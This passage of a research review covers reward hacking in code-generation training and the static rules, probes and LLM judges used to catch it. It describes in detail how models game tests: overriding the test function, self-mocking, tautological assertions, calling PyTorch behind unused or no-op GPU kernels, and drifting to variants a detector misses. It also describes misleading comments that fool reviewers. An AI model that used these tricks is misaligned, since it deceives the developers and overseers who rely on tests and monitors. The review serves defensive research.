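| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 41.2 |

At least 87 percent of correct detections could be flipped in five of the six models, compared with 44 percent in GPT-5-mini. StarCoder2's 99 percent detection rate is weak evidence of skill, because every function in the set was vulnerable and a model that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

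Much of the edits' effect came from optimisation. For one class of edit, random versions flipped 13.2 percent of verdicts, while optimised versions flipped 91.5 percent. Adversarial training helped little. Against edits optimised directly for Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of detections that survived all five attacks from 0.13 to 3.88 percent, but ordinary detection fell from 31.0 to 24.7 percent. The trained model therefore caught only about one vulnerable function in a hundred under all five attacks.

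Thornton (2026) reached a much more encouraging result with a different kind of edit in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. Eight language models reviewed 100 short samples of Python, JavaScript and Java code, each with one vulnerability. They reviewed the samples with and without misleading comments, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95 percent of the flaws without the comments and 94 percent with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93 to 92 percent. The largest fall was from 96 to 92 percent, for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, while DeepSeek Chat rose from 89 to 93. Three open-source models started between 53 and 72 percent and changed by at most 5 points, with no consistent direction. None of the differences was statistically significant, although a sample this small could easily miss a true fall of a few points.

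The two results are compatible. Thornton wrote the comments once, without tuning them to any model, and kept them plausible to a human reader. Sun and colleagues let an optimiser search for whatever worked, whether or not a person would find the result natural. The studies also used different models. The most resistant model Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini, was among the newest in their set, so some of the gap may come from better models. Neither study tested a strong recent reviewer against an author who keeps revising plausible code until it passes, which is the case that matters most for coding agents.

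Thornton also gave the reviewers findings from conventional static analysers to verify. Detection reached 96.9 percent, and the reviewers caught 27 of the 57 flaws they had previously missed. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Thornton had checked beforehand that static tools could detect every vulnerability in the set, and the set had no clean samples on which a wrong hint could mislead a reviewer. The scoring also counted a detection whenever the reply contained a keyword for the flaw, so a reviewer that repeated the tool's finding in order to reject it could have received credit.

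### Rules and learned analysers break differently

A rule's mistakes are easier to predict than a learned analyser's. Anyone who reads the rule against `or True` can work out which rewrites will get past it, and comments can't affect a rule that checks the syntax tree. A comment or variable name can change a learned analyser's verdict even though it doesn't change what the code does, and nobody can work out which ones will by reading the model's weights. Learned analysers do cover more cases, though. A language model may well recognise `cost == 0 or cost != 0` as a condition that always holds, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

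Adding a rule to a deny-list may cause false alarms, but it can't create a new miss, because the old rules still flag everything they flagged before. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, as the fall in Llama's ordinary detection shows. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes adversarial training as the primary defence for code models but warns that it can harm performance on ordinary code or fail against new kinds of edit.

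An instruction can sometimes prevent most of the misses that misleading comments cause. The five commercial reviewers missed 14 flaws only when misleading comments were present. When Thornton told them to treat comments as untrusted, that number fell to 4.

Another repair is to remove the misleading text before analysis. This is safe for rules that check only the code's structure. Thornton advises against it for language models because comments also carry useful context, and cites DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93 to 89 percent when the comments were stripped. But its rate on the original uncommented code was also 89 percent, and the rise to 93 percent with comments was not statistically significant, so the drop may be noise.

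Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection. Christodorescu and Jha recovered signatures using only the detector's verdicts, and Sun and colleagues flipped 87 percent of GPT-4o's correct detections with edits optimised on another model.

### How much of this applies to coding agents

Malware authors set out to hide something. A coding agent may have no such aim, and may write an empty test because it was the first one that passed. The miss rates on disguised viruses are therefore a poor guide to how often a rule will miss an agent's gaming. An agent that doesn't know about the rule may write `or True` in its plainest form, which a text search will catch. But the pattern is still fragile, because a change in the text can defeat it whatever the reason for the change. Finding out whether a rule will hold up requires testing it on rewritten examples, since neither the laboratories' certificates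 nor the language models' scores on unaltered code predicted performance on rewritten code.

In one respect, the comparison with virus scanners makes rules look more effective against agents than they are. Virus scanners could match exact text because viruses spread as copies, and even new viruses borrowed from old ones. An agent writes fresh code for each task, so a rule has to describe a whole class of gaming from the start, and the agent can still switch to a kind the rule doesn't cover.

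Python source is easier to analyse than malware, which usually arrives as machine code. Even telling instructions from data is difficult and error-prone in machine code, whereas a parser recovers the structure of Python source exactly. Heavy disguise would also stand out in a repository. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda worried about false alarms from companies that hide their code from outsiders, but a team has little reason to accept test code that it can't read, so it could reject encoded or deliberately obscured code with little downside. That would remove many of the hardest cases for static analysis but leave simpler ones such as self-mocking, which takes two lines of readable Python. The 2003 finding that simple changes were enough to evade scanners is therefore more relevant to agents than the 2007 disguises that are provably hard to analyse.

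A reviewer may also read a code change, whereas people rarely read the code of a program that arrives by email. How much this helps depends on the reviewer. Sun and colleagues studied automated gates with no human review. A programmer might quickly reject the strange text that an optimiser can produce but accept a readable, useless test. Thornton's results suggest that comments claiming code is safe don't usually fool a strong language model. But a vulnerability can be found in the code itself, while recognising gaming often requires knowing what a test was supposed to check. Thornton makes a similar distinction to explain why instructions hidden in scientific papers had swayed language models acting as peer reviewers, a task with more room for judgement.

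The case for running the code is stronger for agents than it was for malware. A virus scanner has to classify a suspect program before it runs on someone's machine, so running it safely first requires a separate, isolated system. A team that uses coding agents already runs the tests they write. The team can also run those tests on the buggy function, where a tautological assertion will still pass however the agent phrased it. Running the code on known inputs helps less when a function is hard-coded to return the expected answers for them, because it behaves like a correct function on those inputs.

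## What happens when a model is trained against a rule?

Training can lead a model to exploit a weakness in a rule without anyone looking for one, unlike a virus writer, who has to find a way past a scanner. In the delivery example, training favoured self-mocking over an honest test. How far this goes depends on how hard it is to do the task honestly and whether the model ever tries something the rule doesn't cover. How training treats flagged attempts also matters, though less than one might expect.

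### Zero reward, penalty and exclusion

The simplest way to use a rule in training is to give every flagged attempt zero reward, regardless of its test results. A penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the attempt's reward. Exclusion, which researchers also call screening or filtering, leaves flagged attempts out of the calculation that updates the model.

The differences are easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm that all the experiments below use. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

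If a flagged attempt gets zero reward, it scores the same as an honest failure. This discourages the trick as long as another attempt in the group succeeds. If none does, all the rewards are equal and the update changes nothing, so the trick can persist on very hard problems. A large enough penalty puts a flagged attempt below an honest failure, which discourages the trick even on those problems. But it also makes false alarms more harmful, because good work that triggers the rule can score below an honest failure too.

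Excluding flagged attempts from training neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour in them directly, and a false alarm removes only one training example. However, when fewer attempts remain, each has more influence on the update, which is dangerous if some are tricks that the rule missed.

### A race between honest work and a missed variant

Suppose a model produces only three kinds of output: honest attempts, a trick that the rule catches, and a variant of the trick that it misses. Let p_i be the share of outputs of kind i, and r_i their average reward. A simple formula for one update multiplies each share by exp(r_i) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

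new p_i = p_i exp(r_i) / (sum of p_j exp(r_j) over all kinds j)

At the start, 89.9 percent of outputs are honest attempts, 10 percent use a trick the rule catches and 0.1 percent use a variant it misses. Honest attempts succeed one time in five, so they earn 0.2 on average. The trick earns 0 and the variant earns 1.

| Updates | Honest attempts (%) | Caught trick (%) | Missed variant (%) | Average reward | Tasks really solved (%) |
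|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 85.6 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 0.29 | 17.1 |
| 9 | 39.9 | 0.7 | 59.4 | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 94.2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

For the first few updates the rule seems to be working, since the caught trick declines and honest work gains. By the ninth update, the missed variant has overtaken honest work. The ratio of its share to the honest share grows by a factor of exp(1 − 0.2), or about 2.2, with each update. The variant's share starts out 899 times smaller, so it catches up after ln(899)/0.8, or about 8.5, updates. Without the rule, the more common trick, which the rule catches, would also have earned 1 and would have overtaken honest work by the third update. The rule therefore keeps honest work ahead for about six more updates. These updates are much larger than real training steps, so only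 comparisons between cases are meaningful.

If honest attempts earn 0.9 instead of 0.2, the variant's relative gain per update shrinks to a factor of exp(0.1), and it needs about 68 updates to catch up. So the pressure to game is stronger on hard tasks. On an easy task, a real model may also become reliable at honest work before the variant is common enough to matter.

A heavy penalty eliminates the caught trick sooner, while exclusion leaves its share roughly where it was. In both cases the variant gains on honest work at the same rate, because the caught trick's reward doesn't appear in the ratio between the other two. The formula makes an important simplification by treating the kinds of output as unrelated. In a real network they depend on the same weights, so discouraging one trick may also discourage others that resemble it.

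Training can't reinforce a variant that the model never samples, because that variant never earns a reward. In the formula, a share of exactly zero stays at zero. In practice, the model makes a limited number of attempts, so a variant with a very small share may also go unsampled. With 256 attempts per step, an output with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in roughly one step in four, and one with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 3,900 steps, which is longer than many experiments run. The rarer output can still become more likely before it is sampled if training reinforces something similar.

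Nothing in the formula represents knowledge of the rule or a wish to evade it. The variant wins because it exists and pays more.

Rules are especially weak here because their misses are systematic. Consistent verdicts are convenient in an audit, but in training they mean that a variant that gets through once will get through every time. The rule in the example initially catches 99 percent of all gaming, yet the model still learns to game. A detector that misses any trick at random one time in ten lets more gaming through at first, but each trick then earns only 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 from honest work, so training favors honest work.

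### Training with a loophole left open

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would run the tests. If an answer defined a function with the same name, it replaced the real one. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed only its own version of the tests.

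Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. Models trained without any intervention found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, they hacked about 79 percent of the time on evaluation problems. In another 14 percent of cases, they solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers then tried four kinds of monitor. They tested each one separately with exclusion and with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. The ground-truth monitor used the real tests to identify every hack, and a degraded version gave wrong verdicts at random. The other two were a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. None was a static rule, so the results concern training against detectors in general. The researchers ran each setting three times.

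| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Ground truth with random errors | 90% or 70% | At 90%, one run of three hacked (15% hacking on average); at 70%, no run above 20% | More hacking than with the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacking | One run of three hacked |
| LLM judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Two runs of three hacked |

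A monitor's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would hack. The judge was wrong about half the time, but it flagged around 85 to 95 percent of hacks, which, combined with a penalty, was enough to keep hacking down. It evidently also flagged a lot of honest work, and the models' coding ability suffered. Each setting had only three runs, so chance could explain some of the other differences, such as the probe doing better than a more accurate monitor whose errors were random.

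In the hacked run at 90 percent accuracy, the monitor's errors were random, so the model had no weakness to exploit. A correct answer earned a reward of 3.0, valid formatting earned another 0.5, and a caught hack was penalized 3.0. A caught hack therefore netted 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so on problems the model couldn't solve, hacking earned more reward on average than trying, even though the monitor caught nine hacks in ten. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would have lowered the average for hacking to −0.10 and removed the incentive. If a rule always misses a variant of the hack, no penalty can remove the incentive to use it, because the penalty is never applied.

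Unflagged hacking grew in the runs that hacked, though not always because the monitor got worse. In the run just described, the monitor stayed about as accurate and missed a tenth of the hacks, but the number of hacks grew. Across all the runs that hacked, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose. *Steering RL Training* treats this as suggestive of evasion. In one run with exclusion, the judge became less accurate as superficial features of the answers changed, until nearly all the answers it let through were hacks.

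However, a fall in overall accuracy is weak evidence of evasion, because accuracy can also fall when hacks become more common. A detector that catches 60 percent of hacks and never flags honest work is right 98 percent of the time when 5 percent of answers are hacks, but 68 percent of the time when 80 percent are, although its miss rate hasn't changed.

### More runs and harder problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to this loophole in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using ten runs per setting and 400 training steps. They also varied the difficulty of the problems. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on a problem set where its initial success rate was 20 percent. On an easier set, where its initial success rate was 49 percent, it hacked in 60 percent of runs and began about 70 steps later on average. This fits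 the worked example, although easier problems reduced the pressure to hack without removing it.

Penalties based on a probe or an LLM judge now failed in most runs. The probe's results probably changed because of its training data. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while the 2026 probe was trained on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues went back to training a probe on the loophole, it suppressed hacking again. Whoever writes a rule likewise has to know which behavior to forbid.

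The study also tested whether random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, with random errors, did at least as well as the probe and the judge, even though the probe and judge were at least as accurate before training. One superficial feature appeared in 29 percent of hacks by models trained with the judge, compared with 5 percent of hacks by models trained without a monitor, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks that had it. This is better evidence of adaptation than a fall in overall accuracy because the comparison includes only hacks.

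Excluding hacks from training failed in four runs out of ten, even with ground-truth labels. Those labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so replacing tests became more common. A static rule against defining a function with the evaluator's name would have flagged these answers too. Flagging every answer that replaces the tests, including those with correct solutions, may therefore be an advantage in training, even if the extra flags look like false alarms in an audit.

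Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but could also make training collapse. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40 percent of runs ended with the model producing wrong answers that the probe did not flag. Some of these answers made no attempt at the problem. The penalty had become such a large part of the reward that the model gained more by avoiding it than by solving problems.

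### When the detector covers the whole loophole

Training against a fixed check may still work despite these results. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where a very simple check can catch every hack. The task is the Countdown arithmetic game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two short files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a test. The model returns both files, and the training reward is 1 if the returned test passes. A second score, not used in training, checks the answer against the original problem. A hack is an attempt that passes the returned test with a wrong answer.

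To get a wrong answer past the test, the model has to change the test or a part of the problem outside the blank. The environment's designers point out that comparing the returned files with the originals will therefore expose every hack. The comparison doesn't need to recognise any particular trick because, like an allow-list rule, it permits changes only in the blank and treats all others as tampering. It could still raise a false alarm if the model harmlessly reformatted a file.

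Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at arithmetic. The team then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning, keeping only examples whose tests passed. About 1.2 percent of these examples were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack when trained directly, then hacked in 96 percent of evaluation problems. The small share of hacks in the examples had made the behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to find and amplify.

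For the most susceptible model, a hack normally earned a reward of 1, and penalties reduced this to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, while an honest failure earned 0. Every penalty brought hacking below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it further. The share of puzzles the model solved honestly kept rising. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than an honest failure. The penalties still worked because the model could learn to solve most puzzles honestly. On puzzles it couldn't solve, it still had some incentive to hack, which may explain why the penalties did not eliminate hacking.

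Removing the hacks from the examples before the preparatory training worked better still. After the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of puzzles, the best result of any method. Unlike exclusion during reinforcement learning, this filter runs once on a fixed set of examples, so the model has no chance to adapt to it. The filter does require a reliable check of every answer.

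### The same game with a partial detector

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same environment with a detector that covered only part of the loophole. The detector flagged every test that the model had replaced with one that trivially passes, but it did not flag two other kinds of hack, in which the model removed a constraint from the test or substituted an easier problem. After preparatory training like that in the original study, the three kinds made up 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts.

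When training penalized flagged attempts, the trivial tests disappeared, and the share of attempts that removed the constraint rose to about 26 percent. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the worked example suggests. Anyone relying on the detector could have concluded that the model had stopped hacking.

One of the study's six simpler experiments used a detector even closer to a text-matching rule. A very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for using any of four intensifying words, three of which the detector flagged. When trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model settled on the fourth word, consistently answering that a banana is "indeed" yellow. Across the six experiments, the detector missed almost all of the resulting models' hacks, whether training used penalties or exclusion.

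Ward and colleagues chose these environments and detectors because penalties failed in them, so their results show that penalties can fail, but not how often. They also prepared their main model on examples that included hacks, which made hacks the detectors don't flag more likely to appear. Still, their results and the original study support the conclusion that a penalty can work well if the detector covers every route to unearned reward that the model is likely to try. If the detector misses one of those routes, the size of the penalty matters much less.

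The researchers' proposed remedy uses the detector without changing the reward. It adds two sets of weights to the model. Flagged attempts update only one set, which they remove after training, while unflagged attempts update both. In the Countdown experiment, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero after they removed that set. The model kept using the trivial test during training because training didn't penalize this, so there was little pressure to learn the tricks that the detector missed. A drawback is that useful skills can end up in the removed weights too.

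### Has the gaming stopped, or only the flags?

A low flag rate can mean that a model has stopped gaming or that it games in ways the detector misses. In the worked example, the share of flagged outputs falls from 10 to 0.7 percent in nine updates, while total gaming rises from about 10 to 60 percent. A rising average reward doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because reward would also rise if the model were getting better at the task. The drop in the share of tasks actually solved, from 18 to 8 percent, shows that the model is still gaming.

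Telling the two apart therefore requires a measure of success that the model can't alter and that isn't used in training. Held-out tests can serve as one if they cover the task well. Countdown-Code checks the answer against the original problem, so it counts hacks of any form. Wong and colleagues run the real tests and also evaluate their models with the loophole closed, which shows how well the models can do the task without it. If the training reward climbs while such a measure stays flat or falls, the model is probably earning reward without doing the task.

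A model can stop hacking and also stop solving anything, so the hacking rate alone isn't enough to judge the result of training. In *Countdown-Code*, a strict instruction not to tamper with the test quickly suppressed hacking, but the share of puzzles solved fell to zero.

A second LLM judge is a weaker check than a true measure of success. Wong and colleagues took outputs from models trained against one judge and showed them to three judges that had played no part in the training. The original judge's accuracy had fallen by 43 percent, and the accuracy of the other three fell by 30 to 34 percent, so the hacks had become harder for them to recognise too. The model's written reasoning can also become unreliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising signs of gaming in a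 model's reasoning can lead it to hide those signs and continue gaming.

Many real tasks have no exact measure of success. For these, a team can read a random sample of high-reward attempts that the detector did not flag. If a quarter of them are hacks, as in the partial-detector experiment, a sample of twenty will almost certainly contain at least one. If only 1 percent are hacks, the team needs to read about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. The readers also have to recognise the hacks, and a rewritten test is easier to recognise than a subtly useless one. To see whether the detector's miss rate is rising, the team can repeat this during training and run the detector on every confirmed hack.

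Good results on the training tasks may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the hacks were mostly hard-coded answers to visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, 3 percent were hacks before this training, 38 percent after training without a penalty, and as few as 15 percent after training with one.

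## What did GPU-kernel training show about syntactic rules?

In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers built the loopholes deliberately. Teams training models to write GPU code encountered gaming without planting any loopholes, and several responded with syntactic rules.

A GPU is a processor that does many small calculations at once, and a kernel is a routine that runs on it. Most machine-learning programmers never write kernels and instead call PyTorch, a library whose operations come with kernels that specialists have already tuned. A custom kernel can still be faster, often through fusion, which combines several operations so that the GPU doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language, or in Triton, which is closer to ordinary Python.

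Most of the studies here use the KernelBench benchmark. The model receives a short PyTorch reference program and must return a version that uses kernels it wrote itself. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that could be fused, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. An evaluator runs both programs on random inputs, compares the outputs and measures the speed. The basic trick is to call PyTorch instead of writing kernels, which guarantees a correct answer at about the speed of the reference.

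### Banning the library call

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of the reference PyTorch program divided by the kernel's. An incorrect one earned nothing. Returning the PyTorch program unchanged would therefore have earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. Honest work initially earned far less. On the evaluation tasks, an average run of QwQ-32B before this training found a correct kernel 11 percent of the time, even with eight rounds of revision, and its average speedup was 0.08 with failures counted as zero, giving a score of about 0.11.

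In early experiments with smaller models, copying the reference was common. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, hacks are likely to be the only attempts that earn a reward. Their version of GRPO makes this worse because it divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If only one of sixteen attempts earns a reward, it gets a weight of about 3.9, however small the reward. If eight earn the same reward, each gets a weight of 1.

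The team switched to the stronger QwQ-32B and gave zero reward to any code that contained:

- PyTorch's neural-network modules or functions, because models had copied the reference
- the words `try` or `except`, because models had attempted a kernel and fallen back on PyTorch if it failed
- the word `pass`, because models had inherited the reference's method and added nothing of their own

The first rule describes the offence fairly directly, but it needs exceptions because the prompt allowed PyTorch's containers and parameters, and a kernel that the paper presents as a success uses them. The other two rules describe how the models happened to write the trick. `pass` is a placeholder with many legitimate uses, and a class can inherit a method without it. Such rules would raise many false alarms in an audit, but these matter less in training, because a model can learn to write legitimate kernels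 without `try` or `pass`.

QwQ-32B found a subtler shortcut on Level 2. It fused the lightweight operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues counted this as hacking and extended the ban to all of PyTorch's functional operators. Under such a ban, a model can end up doing useful work. On one task, a convolution followed by three lightweight functions, the trained model wrote its own convolution. Its first version was 1.06 times as fast as the reference, and its seventh 1.93 times.

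Training raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 56 to 82 percent, with sixteen runs per task. Baronio and colleagues don't report how often the model hacked before and after they introduced the rules, so their study is weak evidence of how well the rules worked, though it is good evidence of which tricks models find.

### Requiring a marker

Li and colleagues trained AutoTriton, a model with 8 billion parameters, in 2025 with a rule that required something instead of forbidding it. Code earned zero unless it contained `@triton.jit`, a marker that tells Triton to compile the function below it for the GPU. The following toy program satisfies the rule:

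```python
@triton.jit
def add_kernel(a, b, out):
    ...

def forward(a, b):
    return torch.add(a, b)
```

The program defines a kernel but never calls it, so PyTorch does the addition. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports hacks of this kind in code from the released AutoTriton model. By the paper's definition, about 10 percent of the model's output on Level 1 was hacking, even though its training had enforced the marker rule. The rule detects the marker correctly, but the marker shows only that a kernel exists, not that the program calls it.

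Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, compared AutoTriton and another specialised model, KernelLLM, with the general models they were built from. They sampled ten programs for each Level 1 task. They classed failures as syntactically invalid if the code had no marked kernel, and as functionally invalid if it had a kernel but left the real work to PyTorch or did no meaningful work. Both specialised models produced more functionally invalid code than their base models.

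The share of Level 2 tasks with at least one valid program in ten attempts fell from 49 percent for AutoTriton's base model to 11 percent for AutoTriton. On Level 1, it rose from 91 to 97 percent. The marker rule may have contributed to both changes, since it rewards a model for including a kernel whether or not the kernel performs the computation.

KernelLLM complicates this explanation because it was trained without reinforcement learning, so no reward shaped its behaviour. It learned by imitating KernelBook, a collection of PyTorch programs paired with compiler-generated Triton code. Woo and colleagues print an example from KernelBook in which PyTorch performs a convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. A model can learn to delegate to PyTorch by copying such examples. AutoTriton also learned from worked examples before its reinforcement learning, so the comparison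 can't show how much of the change came from optimisation under the rule.

### Adding a check on what the kernel does

Woo and colleagues built a two-layer verifier for their own 8-billion-parameter model, TritonRL. The first layer checks for the marker. The second combines a linter with an LLM judge. The linter checks that the code calls its kernels and flags reliance on PyTorch modules, and the judge decides whether the kernel really implements the operation. Code must pass both layers, compile, and match the reference on five random inputs to earn a reward.

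The researchers scored the finished models' outputs with and without the second layer, but did not train a version of TritonRL without it. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts counted as correct. The two versions of TritonRL learned from different teacher models' examples before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Level 1, with second layer | Level 1, without | Level 2, with second layer | Level 2, without |
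|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TritonRL's base model | 23 | 25 | 0 | 56 |
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as teacher, before RL | 54 | 60 | 13 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as teacher, after RL | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B as teacher, before RL | 64 | 73 | 13 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS 120B as teacher, after RL | 76 | 78 | 23 | 30 |

On Level 1, AutoTriton loses 30 points when the second layer applies, while the two versions of TritonRL lose 3 and 2. Woo and colleagues conclude that their model learned to write genuine code. The Level 2 results give that conclusion less support. The version taught by DeepSeek-R1 loses 54 points there, the same as before reinforcement learning. The version taught by GPT-OSS loses 7, but it lost only 12 before. The difference between these versions therefore comes much more from the choice of teacher than from training against the verifier.

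Woo and colleagues trained both versions only on tasks like those in Level 1. When they trained the DeepSeek-R1 version on Level 2 tasks instead, the share of Level 2 tasks with a valid program fell from 55 percent before reinforcement learning to 50 percent after it. They suggest that success on these tasks was too rare to teach the model much, which is the usual weakness of giving zero reward on hard problems.

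The scores also depend on what the judge counts as cheating. Its instructions forbid leaving any of the core computation to PyTorch, and they require the kernel to address a known performance bottleneck and use the GPU's parallelism efficiently. A slow kernel that doesn't cheat could fail those last two requirements. The evaluation prompt also allowed models to replace some operators and leave others unchanged, so some of the code that the judge rejects on Level 2 followed the prompt. The Level 2 score of Claude 3.7, which had no special training for this benchmark, fell from 65 to 14 percent under the same check.

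This comparison favors TritonRL because the verifier that scores it was also used in its training. Its low rate of invalid code on Level 1 therefore doesn't prove that it stopped cheating.

### Following references to a kernel

Makora, a company that builds tools for GPU programming, used a more thorough static check when it fine-tuned GPT-5 to write Triton code. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe six kinds of hack that they observed:

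- **Baseline kernel:** the code simply calls PyTorch's own operator.
- **Identity kernel:** PyTorch does the work, and a custom kernel copies the result.
- **No-op kernel:** a custom kernel makes no difference, for example by adding zeros.
- **Unused output:** a custom kernel runs, but the program ignores its result.
- **Ghost optimization:** the custom kernel is in a branch that never runs.
- **Forgotten kernel:** the code defines a kernel and never invokes it.

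The static check looks for a path from the program's entry point to a kernel. It parses the code into a syntax tree and lists the kernels. Then it starts at the class that the evaluator will call and collects every name the class mentions. Whenever a name refers to a function or class defined at the top level of the file, the check collects the names in that definition too. It continues until it finds nothing new. If the collected names include none of the kernels, the code receives zero.

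In this toy program, `ModelNew` is the entry point and `double_kernel` is a custom kernel defined elsewhere in the file:

```python
class ModelNew:
    def forward(self, x):
        return double(x)

def double(x):
    if x is not None:
        return x * 2
    return launch(double_kernel, x)
```

The check starts at `ModelNew`, follows the name `double` to that function, and accepts the program because it finds `double_kernel` there. But every real input makes the condition true, so PyTorch does the multiplication and the kernel never runs, which makes this a ghost optimization. Tehrani and colleagues write that the analysis ensures the code contains a kernel that is "actually launched during evaluation", but it only ensures that the code mentions one somewhere along a path from the entry point.

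The check reliably rejects a program that contains no kernel, or whose only kernel is forgotten. But once it finds one reachable kernel, it accepts any number of forgotten ones, and library calls for the rest of the task. It also can't rule out identity kernels, no-op kernels or unused outputs, because in all three cases the program refers to a kernel and runs it.

An LLM judge, GPT-5 itself, therefore examines the code that passes the static check. Its prompt lists the known kinds of hack, and the judge can label a new one "unknown". Because the static check runs first, the judge doesn't have to examine code that contains no usable kernel. After training, the share of problems solved correctly on the first attempt rose from 43.7 to 77.0 percent. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often either defence flagged code or what happened without it, so the improvement is little evidence of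 whether the defences worked.

### Recording whether a kernel runs

Liu and colleagues observed which kernels ran instead of searching the code for a path to one. Their training environment, KernelGYM, modifies the part of Triton that launches kernels to record each one that executes. Some hacked programs had skipped their kernels in only one of PyTorch's two modes, training and evaluation, so KernelGYM tests both. It marks a program as incorrect if it executes no Triton kernel in either mode. Rewriting a condition or moving a kernel into a helper function doesn't change the record.

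*DRTriton* (2026), another study of Triton training, also tests whether the program really uses the kernel. After a linter finds the marker, the verifier replaces each kernel with one that does nothing. If the output is still right, the original kernel contributed nothing. This check resembles mutation testing.

The table compares these checks on Makora's six kinds of hack. The entries follow from how the checks work and assume that the program contains no other kernel.

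| Kind of hack | Marker rule | Path to a kernel | Launch record | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Forgotten kernel | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ghost optimization | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Unused output | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Identity kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |
| No-op kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |

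The replacement test usually misses an identity kernel because the program's output passes through it. If the kernel stops copying, the output is wrong, so the kernel appears necessary. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a coding model for industrial use, combines a count of completed kernel launches with a static check for kernels that store loaded values unchanged. The static check can do better than the replacement test here, and it catches plain copies that a launch count misses. Detecting a kernel that adds zero before storing the value would require a broader rule or an analysis of the arithmetic.

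### Training with and without the launch check

Liu and colleagues ran the only direct comparison in this group of studies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with KernelGYM's check and again without it, with the other settings unchanged. They then applied the check to both models and measured the share of Level 2 attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the reference. The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other kept improving and finished clearly ahead.

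This is good evidence that the check helped in their setup, although they don't mention repeating either run. They also don't report how often the unchecked model hacked. Hacking is probably why its progress stopped, but the curve alone doesn't establish that.

During training, the share of the larger, 14-billion-parameter model's Level 2 outputs flagged by the launch check fell from about 20 to 3 percent. On Level 1, the final share was 1.7 percent, compared with about 10 percent for AutoTriton. These figures cover only hacks that the launch check can catch, so a model that had switched to identity kernels would also have a low rate. The comparison with AutoTriton also involves different model sizes, training data and checks.

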